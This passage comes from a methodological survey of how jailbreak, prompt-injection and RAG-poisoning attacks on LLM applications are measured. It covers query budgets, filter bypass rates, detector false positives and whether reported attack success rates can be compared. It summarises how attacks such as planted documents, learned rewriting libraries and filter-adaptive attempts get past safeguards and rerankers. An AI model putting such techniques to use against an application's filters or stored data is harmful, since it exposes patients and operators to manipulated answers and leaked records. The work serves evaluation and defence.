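The obvious solution is to share the cost. With L learning calls, n later cases and an average of c calls per case, the full cost per case is

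L / n + c.

This attacker averages 23 calls per case over 100 cases and 3.2 over 10,000. Compared with a rival that needs 15 calls per case and no learning, the library attack uses fewer calls in total after 2,000 / (15 − 3), or about 167 cases. Reporting L and c separately is more useful than choosing an n, because nobody knows how many cases a real attacker has in mind.

In its first stage, the attack in *JailbreakSkill* chooses from 16 ways of rewriting a request and records which have worked on similar requests. Its query count includes the target calls it learns from. On AdvBench, averaged over eight models, choosing with this record took 4.14 calls per request, compared with 5.98 for choosing at random, and raised ASR@10 from 63.9 to 72.0 percent.

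This kind of learning makes the test cases depend on each other. The last of the 520 requests can benefit from up to 519 earlier ones, so the average depends on the order and number of requests. Evaluators could shuffle the requests several times and plot the calls per case against position in the sequence to see whether the attack was still improving at the end.

In the second stage, another model studies the failures and writes new rewriting methods. Wen and colleagues report that success against GPT-5.4 on AdvBench rises from 13.9 to 62.5 percent. But the budget also rises from 10 target calls to 30, and attacks without the second stage improve too.

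| Attack on GPT-5.4 | ASR@10 (%) | ASR@30 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 29.4 | 45.2 |
| ReNeLLM | 17.3 | 33.5 |
| TAP | 19.6 | 28.5 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.7 | 18.8 |
| JailbreakSkill | 13.9 | 62.5 |

The other four gain 9 to 16 points from the larger budget. JailbreakSkill gains 48.6, so the new methods probably account for most, but not all, of its improvement. The budget excludes the calls for analysing failures and writing new methods, which go to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model than the one that writes the prompts. Wen and colleagues report those costs separately.

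A fairer test of a library uses requests that weren't used to build it. Wen and colleagues tested seven of the new methods on unseen requests, allowing one target call per request. The average success rate was 36.2 percent on the models for which the attack had developed the methods, and 40.6 and 25.6 percent on two other models. These figures measure c without L, which is the right measure for an attacker who downloads someone else's library.

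### What changes when the target retrieves

ASR@B, the budget curve and the charge for failures all work for the clinic's assistant if a target call is counted as one reply from the whole application, because a single message may trigger several searches and model calls. Each query also retrieves up to k records, so a query budget for extraction needs to be reported with k and the number of distinct records per query.

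Memory also makes an agent's query efficiency harder to measure. In the *Fair ASR* experiments, a failed prompt leaves no trace in the target. But if the clinic's assistant saves a note after each conversation, the note from a failed attempt may help or hinder the next one. Evaluators need to reset the memory between test cases, but not between attempts within a case, because a real attacker couldn't reset it either.

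*SNAPRAG* (2026) tests query efficiency on retrieval directly, comparing extraction attacks on three agents with a budget of 2,000 queries. Its own attack reaches extraction rates of 69.7, 68.5 and 79.3 percent, compared with 57.4, 68.1 and 49.2 percent for the closest competing results. On the second agent, its lead at the full budget is negligible.

The same paper separates the choice of queries from the instruction that makes the model output the retrieved text. It keeps the query generator of an earlier attack, PirateRAG, and replaces the rest with its own extraction method. The number of queries needed to extract 50 percent falls from 1,671 to 855 on one agent, but only from 1,379 to 1,291 on another. A low query count, like total leakage, can therefore reflect how well the attack gets the model to copy retrieved text as well as how well it chooses queries.

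#### Fewer queries, but for which result?

*BudgetLeak* (2025) shows that the number of queries an attack needs depends on how success is measured. The attack tests whether a record is in the store by asking for answers of different maximum lengths. (The "budget" in its name is this length limit, not a number of queries.) The full version sends 14 queries per record. With a LLaMA model, 11 of them add little to AUC or accuracy, since cutting the number to three lowers the AUC only from 0.980 to 0.974 and accuracy from 95.9 to 94.0 percent.

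But the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent falls from 11.5 to 1.3 percent. An attacker who wants to be nearly certain that a particular person is a patient at the clinic therefore makes almost 90 percent fewer correct identifications.

#### Planted texts that need no queries

An attacker who plants a text may never query the application. Black-box PoisonedRAG, for example, sends no queries to the application because its planted text takes effect when somebody else asks the expected question. It would therefore rank first in any comparison based on the number of those queries. *RIPRAG* (2025) uses queries to adjust its planted text according to the application's replies. Comparing the two fairly requires at least two budgets, one for queries and one for planted texts.

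*DiscourseFlip* (2026) counts the planted documents needed to affect 100 target questions. An attack that writes one document per question needs 100, while an attack whose documents each serve several related questions needs fewer. Reusing documents this way is similar to spreading the work of learning an attack over many targets.

Planted texts don't behave like repeated tries, however. In *MIRAGE* (2025), where the attacker doesn't know the users' questions in advance, one planted text aimed at a particular fact succeeds in 78.3 percent of cases and five succeed in 90.2 percent. The formula for independent tries predicts more than 99.9 percent for five. When the attack targets a whole document, going from one text to five raises success from 46.8 to 53.9 percent, while the formula predicts 95.7. The texts compete for the same five retrieval slots and influence the same answer, so adding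 a text doesn't give the attacker a separate chance, as another query would.

*InceptionRAG* uses both kinds of resource. It plants two texts per question, after testing their wording by sending the question and both texts to the application. With Gemini on MS-MARCO, its success rate is 22.0 percent with one query per question and 83.3 percent with up to 25, which gives two points on an ASR-budget curve. The first point is uncertain because the paper also reports that 51.9 percent of the successes in the larger run came from the first query. That would be 43 percent of all questions, about twice the 22.0 percent reported for one query. On Natural Questions, the same calculation gives 54 percent, close to the 50.0 percent measured directly.

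Neither figure covers the attack's initial learning phase. Before the attack adapts to individual questions, it searches for two phrases that work across many of them, testing each candidate on a sample of questions. The paper reports this search in minutes, not queries. On HotpotQA, it took 39.3 minutes with Gemini and 234.1 with Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning, but the difference may reflect how fast the models reply more than how many queries the search needed. A clinic watching its query log would see all the search queries, but the reported average of 1.6 to 4.1 queries per success excludes them.

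## What does a safety-filter bypass rate measure?

Papers use "bypass rate" and similar names for at least four quantities, whose values can range from 15 to 40 percent for the same attacks on the same filter. Interpreting any of them also requires the filter's false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate queries or documents it blocks.

### Where the filter sits

The clinic could put a filter at five points:

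1. on the query, before the assistant searches its store
2. on the retrieved texts, before they enter the prompt
3. on a note, before the assistant saves it to memory
4. on the reply, before the user sees it
5. on an action, such as sending a file, before the assistant carries it out

An attack may have to get past several of these filters. A malicious note might pass a filter on memory writes today, and a filter on actions might still stop the file from leaving the clinic next month. The mail tool that rejected 15 of 60 messages in the earlier example acted as a filter on actions, with a bypass rate of 75 percent. A bypass rate is therefore hard to use unless the evaluator says which filter it applies to.

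The bypass rate also depends on what the filter is designed to detect. An output filter for harmful content isn't designed to catch a wrong dose or the vague replies that count as soft failures, so nearly all attacks that produce them will pass it.

Many defences aren't filters. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing prompt injection, distinguishes detection-based defences, which identify whether a text contains an injected prompt, from prevention-based ones, which try to keep the model on its task even when the text contains one. Only detection-based defences have a bypass rate. In the KDD 2026 benchmark, for example, it can be measured for Query block and Threshold, which are filters, but not for System block and Summary, which are instructions to the model.

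Evaluators also have to distinguish queries the filter blocks from queries the model refuses. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, that a user can sometimes get past a refusal by rephrasing, whereas a blocked input never reaches the model. Suppose the clinic's filter blocks 50 of 100 attack queries and the model refuses another 30. The filter's bypass rate is 50 percent, but an evaluator who counted every unanswered query as blocked would report 20 percent. Some filters return a ready-made refusal, so the replies alone may not show the difference, and the evaluator needs the filter's log.

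If the filter is a language model, it may refuse to give a verdict. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injected web pages, leaves refused and malformed verdicts out of its detection metrics unless it explicitly counts refusals as flags. This choice can change the bypass rate considerably if a model often refuses to process attacks.

### Four rates from one experiment

Suppose an evaluator runs 200 attacks on the clinic's assistant, first without a filter and then with one. Without the filter, 120 attacks succeed. With it, 80 attacks get past the filter, and 30 of those succeed. If each attack that gets past the filter has the same outcome as it did without the filter, the results are as follows.

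| | Filter passes | Filter blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the filter | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Fails without the filter | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Four rates could all be called the bypass rate:

- The pass rate is the share of all attacks that the filter lets through, 80 / 200 = 40 percent.
- The survival rate is the share of previously successful attacks that still succeed, 30 / 120 = 25 percent.
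- The success rate among passed attacks is 30 / 80 = 37.5 percent.
- The end-to-end success rate is 30 / 200 = 15 percent.

The pass rate measures the filter's behaviour, and the survival rate measures how much of the attack's effect remains. The end-to-end rate measures the clinic's exposure to this set of attacks.

With the filter in place, 15 percent of the attacks succeed. This equals the success rate without the filter (60 percent) times the survival rate (25 percent), or the pass rate (40 percent) times the success rate among passed attacks (37.5 percent). Multiplying the success rate without the filter by the pass rate gives 24 percent, or 48 successes, which would be correct only if the filter passed effective and ineffective attacks equally often. Here it passes 25 percent of the effective attacks and 62.5 percent of the rest. This pattern is plausible because an instruction clear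 enough for the model to follow may also be clear enough for the filter to recognise.

If a paper reports only the unfiltered success rate A and the pass rate P, readers can still put limits on the end-to-end rate, provided the filter does nothing except block:

max(0, A + P − 1) ≤ end-to-end rate ≤ min(A, P).

In the example, the limits are 0 and 40 percent, too far apart to be of much use. They are closer together when A is near 100 percent.

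### What published bypass rates count

The bypass rate that Zhang and colleagues report for InceptionRAG is the share of attacks successful without a filter that still produce the false answer with one. To save computation, they didn't test the filters on attacks that had failed without one. All five filters act on retrieved texts. The table shows two of the attacks on MS-MARCO with RAGDefender, a filter that removes groups of very similar passages.

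| Attack | ASR without a filter (%) | Bypass rate (%) | ASR with RAGDefender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HijackRAG | 41.0 | 61.0 | 25.0 |
| InceptionRAG | 83.3 | 52.1 | 42.3 |

A safety-filter bypass rate is the share of attacks that succeed without the filter and still succeed with it on. It doesn't measure how many attacks succeed overall, so an attack that succeeds twice in 100 attempts and survives the filter both times has a bypass rate of 100 percent. HijackRAG has a higher bypass rate than InceptionRAG, but InceptionRAG produces far more false answers with the filter on.

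Multiplying the first two columns should give the third, and it does for HijackRAG. It doesn't for the paper's headline result, InceptionRAG on Natural Questions with AVFilter, which removes passages that attract unusually high attention from the model. The ASR is 88.0 percent without the filter and 72.3 percent with it, and the reported bypass rate is 90.4 percent. If 90.4 percent of the attacks that succeeded without the filter had also succeeded with it, the ASR with the filter would be at least 79.6 percent. The two ASRs imply a bypass rate of at most 82.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues' figures for two other filters on the same dataset are inconsistent in the same way, so the rates may come from separate runs.

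Passing a filter is also harder to define when the filter acts on retrieved texts, because it may remove only one of two planted passages, or remove the genuine passage that contradicts them. Removing the genuine passage might let a previously unsuccessful attack succeed, which a test restricted to previously successful attacks can't detect.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a pass rate, the share of attacks in which the filter flags neither the prompt nor the reply. The study tested ten jailbreaks against seven models and six filters, using 417 forbidden requests. An attack's pass rate can exceed its success rate without a filter. For instance, DeepInception never succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, but OpenAI's moderation filter passed 27 percent of its attempts. The model may have refused many of the attempts that pass, since a refusal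 contains nothing harmful for an output filter to flag.

A low pass rate is therefore better evidence of safety than a high one is of danger. Against Mistral-7B, PAIR succeeded on 94 percent of requests without a filter, and OpenAI's filter passed 18 percent, which puts the end-to-end rate between 12 and 18 percent. Against GPT-4o, CodeChameleon succeeded on 71 percent and the same filter passed 41 percent, so the end-to-end rate could be anywhere from 12 to 41 percent. Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies probably overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice, and the upper limits support this for most of the combinations they tested. (At least one entry must be wrong. PromptGuard flagged 99 percent of PAIR's prompts to GPT-4o, so its pass rate can't be the reported 29 percent.)

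Shire and Kim call the bypass rate "attack success" because they test detectors without the model behind them. *PVDetector* (2026) and *LongPIBench* (2026) call it the false negative rate, the share of attacks that a detector classifies as benign.

### Why the false positive rate matters

A filter can achieve a bypass rate of zero by blocking everything. PromptGuard came close to doing this in tests by Xin and colleagues. Its pass rate was at or near zero for most combinations of attack and model, but it also flagged all 417 benign prompts that they matched by topic to the forbidden requests. LlamaGuard flagged 96 percent of the forbidden requests in their plain form and 6 percent of the benign ones.

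*LongPIBench* tested nine detectors on instructions hidden in long documents such as papers and résumés. When the task was to review a paper, three detectors flagged every paper, with or without an attack, and two flagged none. All five failed to distinguish attacks from ordinary documents, but the three that flagged everything would get a perfect score on bypass rate alone.

#### Rare attacks

Even a filter with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are usually rare. Suppose the clinic's assistant receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks, and the filter blocks 95 percent of attacks and 1 percent of legitimate messages. It blocks 95 attacks and 999 legitimate messages, so only 8.7 percent of the messages it blocks are attacks. If 10,000 of the messages were attacks, that figure would rise to 91.3 percent, while the bypass rate would still be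 5 percent.

The share of flagged messages that are attacks is the filter's precision. If π is the share of messages that are attacks, TPR the share of attacks flagged and FPR the share of legitimate messages flagged, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Test sets often contain about as many attacks as benign texts, which makes precision look much better than it would be in use. One detector that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 above 0.98 on their test data. They calculate that its precision would be 89.3 percent if one message in ten were an attack, but 7.0 percent if one in a thousand were.

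An agent also gives the filter many chances to err in a single task. If the clinic's assistant reads 20 texts to complete a task, and the filter has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each one, the filter will interrupt 18 percent of legitimate tasks. Adding filters raises the risk further. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for web agents, combined several detectors and found that their joint false positive rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates, because they tended to flag different benign texts.

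The share of genuine passages that a filter on retrieved texts removes is only a rough measure of the harm it does. Removing one of five passages that give the same dose may not change the answer, but removing the only passage that gives it leaves the doctor without one. The evaluator should also measure how accurate the answers are with a clean store and the filter on. The main results table in InceptionRAG gives ASR and bypass rate for each filter, but not the share of genuine passages removed or the accuracy with a clean store.

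### Benchmarks that measure over-blocking

*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words that are common in prompt injections, such as "ignore" in a question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning. According to *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, the researchers compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts, then had a language model and three people narrow down the list. They had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences with one, two or three of the words, with 113 prompts in each group.

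The NotInject evaluation reports detectors' accuracy on attacks alongside their accuracy on ordinary benign prompts and on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts. The existing open-source detectors scored below 60 percent on NotInject, so they blocked more than 40 percent of its prompts. Two other products did well on NotInject but missed too many attacks.

Some newer models have much lower false positive rates. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports rates from zero to 10.62 percent for several guard models, with the highest for Granite on prompts with three trigger words. A model that never flagged anything would also score zero, so these rates need to be read alongside the models' detection rates.

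A detector that raises few false alarms on curated prompts can still raise many on other prompts. Shire and Kim retrained a detector with 419 extra harmless examples that contained security-related language. Its false positive rate on similar curated prompts fell from 48.1 to 0.1 percent, but on security-related prompts from public collections it fell only from 31.4 to 31.0 percent.

PIGuard, a detector that Li and colleagues trained to avoid over-blocking, also over-blocks when it screens an agent's tool outputs. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) replayed the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attack, which produced 339 outputs that were certain to be benign. PIGuard flagged 29.5 percent of them, including a message that said only that a password had been updated. If each flag stopped the task, PIGuard would have stopped 59.8 percent of the tasks.

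Liu tested 15 detectors in this way and also measured how many injections each caught when its threshold allowed 1 percent false positives. The table converts those detection rates into pass rates, in percent, for five detectors. BIPIA is a set of emails, tables and code with injected instructions, and τ-bench simulates customer service.

| Detector | Benign AgentDojo outputs flagged (default threshold) | AgentDojo tasks stopped (default threshold) | Pass rate, AgentDojo | Pass rate, τ-bench | Pass rate, BIPIA |
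|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 97.9 | 47.3 | 4.9 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 99.5 | 89.9 | 99.3 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 30.6 | 42.1 | 89.6 |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5 | 17.5 | 27.8 | 84.8 | 96.0 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 0.0 | 62.3 |

At the same false positive rate, PIGuard lets through about one in 20 injections on BIPIA but nearly all on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, which probably explains much of the difference. The detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were essentially unrelated. False positives were more consistent. Detectors that flagged many benign outputs on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench too.

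That consistency may not extend to other kinds of text. Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 0.6 percent of benign outputs in Liu's tests, but in *LongPIBench* it flagged 75 percent of clean papers and 95 percent of clean emails. Document length may explain the difference, but the two studies also set up the detector differently. The clinic would have to test a filter on its own messages and records.

Fixing the false positive rate at 1 percent makes detectors easier to compare, but the evaluator must choose the threshold using a set of benign texts. Liu used the same texts to choose the threshold and measure the result, which favours the detectors, as Liu acknowledges. *PVDetector* used 100 benign queries to set the threshold and different ones for the test. This is sounder, but with only 100 queries, a filter that really flags 3 percent of benign queries would flag at most one about a fifth of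 the time.

### Can a stealth score replace a filter test?

Some evaluations estimate how hard an attack would be to detect by scoring its text. The most common score is perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

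If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Strings of optimised characters usually have a much higher perplexity than fluent prose.

Low perplexity shows only that the text reads naturally. A fluent leaflet with a false dose may have the same perplexity as a genuine one, and a genuine table of laboratory codes may score as high as gibberish. In the RAG Security Bench results, a perplexity filter barely reduced the success of PoisonedRAG's fluent texts.

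Similarity scores are even harder to interpret, because different filters treat the same value in opposite ways. FilterRAG, one of the filters tested on InceptionRAG, removes passages that share too many words with the query. The Threshold defence in the KDD 2026 benchmark removes passages that are not similar enough to the query. A planted text that closely resembles a doctor's question might therefore fail FilterRAG but pass the Threshold defence.

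A single stealth score can't capture differences between filters. On HotpotQA, InceptionRAG's survival rate was 18.3 percent with FilterRAG and 85.5 percent with MIS, which discards passages that contradict the others. The attack and the questions were the same, so most of the difference must come from what each filter looks for.

Perplexity is more useful when an evaluator turns it into a filter with a threshold and measures the filter's two error rates. *PVDetector* includes such a perplexity detector among its baselines. The resulting pass rate is specific to that filter and gives little information about others.

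### Attackers who adapt to the filter

Most of the pass rates above come from attacks written before the test and not adapted to the filter. Shire and Kim assume an attacker who gets no feedback from the detector, and Liu uses the fixed attacks that come with public benchmarks. Liu describes the measured detection rates as upper bounds because an attacker who targeted a specific detector would lower them. The corresponding pass rates are therefore lower bounds. In AutoDojo's test of PIGuard, newly generated attacks sometimes succeeded even though the filter had stopped the fixed attack completely.

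*BrowseSafe++* reports the two situations separately. Its seed ASR counts successes on the first attempt, before any revision, and its overall ASR counts cases where any attempt succeeds. Both use the same 1,024 cases for each target, so the difference between them shows how much the later attempts added.

A comparison can be unfair if only one of the attacks adapts. When a filter stops an InceptionRAG attack that would otherwise have worked, the attack can test up to ten more variants, within its limit of 25 queries per question. The rival attacks use ready-made templates or texts and apparently got no extra attempts. InceptionRAG's lead over them with a filter in place may therefore come partly from the extra attempts and partly from splitting the claim in two, and the published rates don't separate these effects.

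Testing only the attacks that worked best without a filter can also underestimate the risk. Suppose attack A succeeds in 60 percent of cases without a filter, and 25 percent of those successes survive the filter, while the figures for attack B are 30 percent and 80 percent. With the filter, A succeeds in 15 percent of cases and B in 24 percent. An evaluator who picked the strongest unfiltered attack would test A, but an attacker who knew about the filter would prefer B. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) found a similar problem in choosing the order in which to try 30 jailbreaks. Success rates from earlier tests were a good guide at first but became less reliable when the target had a defence.

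An evaluation should state whether the attacker knew which filter was in use, and whether the attacker could see its scores, its verdicts or only the application's final reply. It should give the number of attempts allowed per case, including blocked ones, and say whether the attacker revised the attack against the same filter that produced the reported rate. If the attacker had a private copy of the filter, the evaluation should count trials on that copy separately, because they don't appear among the calls to the target. It should also say what happens after a block. An attacker who can try 100 times in the test might lose access to the clinic's assistant after three blocked messages, in which case the adaptive bypass rate would overstate the risk.

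## When can two reported success rates be compared?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates (ASRs) often don't support conclusions about which attack is better. For example, if one team reports that its planted leaflets misled the clinic's assistant on 70 percent of questions, and another reports 50 percent for a different attack, the first attack may not be better.

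An attack success rate (ASR) can be treated as an estimate of the probability that an attack achieves goals of a certain kind under certain conditions. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. Comparing two ASRs is sound if it makes sense to compare their estimands (conceptual coherence) and if each ASR measures its estimand accurately (measurement validity). A clinical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, and enrolling more patients wouldn't fix that.

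### Two leaflets at the clinic

In this framework, an estimand depends on a success criterion, a distribution of goals and the attack conditions. The two teams might differ on all three.

| Part of the estimand | First team (70 percent) | Second team (50 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | The reply contains the false dose | The reply recommends the false dose |
| Goals | Questions about drugs that only one stored document covers | Questions that doctors asked last month |
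| Conditions | Five leaflets per question, three replies, one success is enough | One leaflet per question, one reply |

Every difference favours the first team, so its attack could be the weaker one. The two rates can be compared if both teams test their attacks under the conditions in the same column. *AttackEval* (2026) is a more extreme case because it defines "attack success rate" as the share of prompts that a defence lets through, which is a pass rate.

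Teams that agree on an estimand can still measure it badly, for instance if their test questions aren't of the intended kind. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier study had used as examples of violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They found that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, might break it in seven and would not break it in two. In the clinic example, the same problem would arise if a dose labelled "false" were correct for children.

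A judge whose false positive or false negative rate differs between systems can also make equal attack success rates (ASRs) look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both, but the expected measured ASRs are 46 and 60 percent.

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows another validity problem. The paper reports an ASR of 88.2 percent and an accuracy of 32.6 percent for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with GPT-4o. These add up to 120.8 percent, so at least a fifth of the replies counted as both hijacked and correct. This can happen because the accuracy measure only requires the correct answer to appear somewhere in the reply. Some of the replies counted as both may have repeated the false answer and others may have rejected it, and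 the totals don't distinguish the two.

Using the same procedure for both systems doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If one operator had tuned its filter on the published test questions, the test would no longer measure how well that filter handles new ones.

### At least one success, or success every time

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2-13B. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings a model uses to choose its words, reported an ASR of 89 percent for it and 31 percent for GCG. GCG had one reply per request, while Generation Exploitation had 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and counted as successful if any of them succeeded. If each reply independently had a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of the 392 would succeed 98 percent of the time.

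Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies per request under every setting so that they could separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

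Other evaluators count an attack as successful only if the same prompt works every time. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all K tries succeed is p^K, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With K = 10, the two rules give very different results.

| Chance per try (%) | At least one success in ten (%) | Ten successes in ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
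| 10 | 65.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 100.0 | 10.7 |
| 95 | 100.0 | 59.9 |

A single-try ASR of 80 percent doesn't determine how many prompts in a test set will succeed at least once in ten tries, or how many will succeed all ten times. If every prompt has an 80 percent chance of working on each independent try, nearly all will succeed at least once, but only about 10.7 percent will succeed all ten times. If 80 percent of the prompts always work and the rest never do, both measures are 80 percent.

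Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) study the stricter rule in *The Great Pretender*. Their measure, Consistency for Attack Success (CAS), multiplies k verdicts, each of which is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise:

CAS(r, k) = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k.

The CAS is a product of verdicts, so it is 0 if any verdict is 0. ASR(k) is the share of prompts with a CAS of 1, and ASR(1) is the ordinary success rate. The experiments test four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and use two versions of the moderation classifier Llama Guard as judges.

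Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's ASR, for example, fell from 96 to 80 percent. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same. When the judge's temperature was 0, so that it always gave the same reply the same verdict, the ASR didn't fall.

That last result suggests that all ten verdicts were on the same reply. If the target had written a new reply each time, some prompts would probably have failed even with a consistent judge. The 12 to 24 points therefore seem to measure how often the judge's verdict on the same reply changes, rather than how often a prompt stops working. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes this noise, but the judge can still make the same error every time.

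Monteuuis and colleagues also apply the rule during the search for a prompt, and here they do resend the prompt to the target each time. Accepting only prompts that succeeded ten times, instead of once, raised the final ASR(10) by 12 to 30 points.

The right rule for counting success over repeated attempts depends on the harm. An attacker who wants one patient's record needs only one success, so the clinic should measure the chance of at least one. Consistency matters more to an attacker who sells a prompt to others. Requiring every attempt to succeed would be a poor measure of a planted leaflet, because a leaflet that misled nine doctors out of ten would count as a failure.

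### Which version of the attack?

Most attacks have settings, such as the instructions for the attacker model or the number of rounds, and papers often report only the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting the ASR of every tested variant along with two summaries:

- Variant sensitivity is (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR. It is 0 if all variants do equally well and approaches 1 if only one works.
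- Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds.

PAIR was run on 100 requests with three instruction templates and one, two or three rounds, which makes nine variants. Against Mistral-7B, the best variant succeeded on 69 percent of requests and the average variant on 39.7 percent. The sensitivity, which is the gap between these two rates divided by the best rate, was 0.425. With three rounds, at least one of the three templates succeeded on 88 percent of requests. For an attack that teaches the model a cipher, the best of 36 variants succeeded on 81 percent of requests and the average variant on 15.9 percent, while at least one variant succeeded on every request.

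The mean and the sensitivity both depend on which variants the evaluator includes. An evaluator could raise any attack's sensitivity by adding variants that nobody would use. Much of PAIR's sensitivity comes from including runs with fewer rounds, which have a smaller budget. Among the three templates at three rounds, the mean is 59 percent and the sensitivity is only 0.145.

Union coverage also counts a request as a success if at least one attempt works, so more attempts tend to raise it. With one round, the three templates succeeded on 19, 17 and 24 percent of requests. Three independent attempts at those rates would cover 48.9 percent, and the observed union was 48 percent. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal conclude that the templates complement each other, but running the best template three times might have covered nearly as much. That control would show how much the variety adds. Union coverage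 is still useful to a defender who expects attackers to try every template.

Choosing the best variant also biases its reported success rate upward. If ten variants each have a true success rate of 20 percent and each is tested on 50 independent cases, the best will score about 29 percent on average, purely by luck. Testing that variant on new cases removes the bias.

### The application is part of the result

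For planted texts, the application's design can matter as much as the choice of attack. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested one attack on all 432 combinations of two datasets, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, two chunk sizes, two chunk overlaps, two models and three database arrangements. The arrangements were a single poisoned database, two copies of the same collection with one poisoned, and two copies with both poisoned.

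They used regression to estimate the average effect of each choice. The table lists the largest effects, converted to percentage points. A dash means the effect wasn't among the five largest for that measure.

| Change | Planted text retrieved | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B instead of Llama 4 Scout | – | +16.9 |
| Graph retriever instead of BM25 (keyword search) | −17.0 | −14.3 |
| Embedding retriever instead of BM25 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
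| MS-MARCO instead of HotpotQA | −10.3 | – |
| Five retrieved texts instead of two | +9.2 | – |
| Two databases instead of one | – | −4.4 |
| Two poisoned databases instead of one | – | +6.2 |

When both databases are poisoned, the last two effects add together, and the ASR is about 2 points higher than with a single poisoned database. Adding a clean copy lowers the ASR by about 4 points.

These averages hide large interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another. The strongest was between dataset and retriever, with an average coefficient of 0.155, followed by dataset, retriever and depth together at 0.134. No other interaction exceeded 0.077. For example, the graph retriever protected the application much better on MS-MARCO than on HotpotQA. The dataset isn't among the top five effects, so its average effect on ASR was at most 4.4 points, but it strongly affected how much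 a better retriever helped. A result from one dataset and one retriever is therefore weak evidence about another pair.

The study covers one attack and 100 pairs of similar questions, so its coefficients won't apply everywhere. Zhang and colleagues found that CorruptRAG's success hardly changed when they varied the number of retrieved texts from 5 to 30 or used three different retrievers. Pereira and colleagues varied the number of texts only from 2 to 5, where each additional text changes the context more.

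Chunking had almost no effect in the factorial study, which compared chunks of 512 and 768 tokens, probably because a planted paragraph fits whole into either. Size did matter in the tests by Nie and colleagues, which used much smaller chunks of 128 to 512 characters. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the success rate of their attack, CRCP, rose from roughly 80 to over 90 percent as the chunks grew.

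#### Reranking

Many applications add a reranker, a model that reads the query together with each retrieved text and keeps only the most relevant texts. Most earlier tests of planted texts left it out. Nie and colleagues ran four attacks on a simple pipeline and on one with both chunking and reranking. These are the attack success rates (ASRs) on Natural Questions with Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
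|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 93.1 | 14.8 |
| The RAG Paradox | 93.3 | 14.2 |
| Joint-GCG | 96.0 | 33.1 |
| CRCP | 92.9 | 91.5 |

CRCP moves from last place to first. The comparison favours CRCP because it was built for the second pipeline, and the other three attacks weren't adapted to that pipeline. Chunking and reranking also changed together, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop each caused.

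*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (ICML 2026) also found that reranking strongly weakens earlier attacks, but that a new attack designed to pass the reranker stays effective even with one planted document. The effect varies between attacks. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a reranker lowered the share of queries that retrieved the planted text only from 84.6 to 73.2 percent, and the attack's success rate by about 11 points. If the clinic's assistant uses a reranker, an ASR measured without one is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed against it.

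### Transfer is a separate estimate

Attackers often develop an attack text on a private system and then use it against an application with a different retriever or model. The success rate on the private system is a direct rate, and the rate on the application is a transfer rate. Chouldechova and colleagues treat these as different estimands. Comparing a direct rate of 60 percent for one attack with a transfer rate of 40 percent for another doesn't show which attack works better in either setting.

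Transfer rates also need a stated denominator. Say an attacker writes 100 leaflets and 60 of them work on a private copy of the assistant. At the clinic, 30 of those 60 work, as do 5 of the 40 that failed on the copy. The transfer rate is 35 percent of all leaflets, or 50 percent of the leaflets that worked on the copy. The second figure is appropriate when the attacker discards failures before planting any leaflets, but it leaves out the effort of writing the discarded ones.

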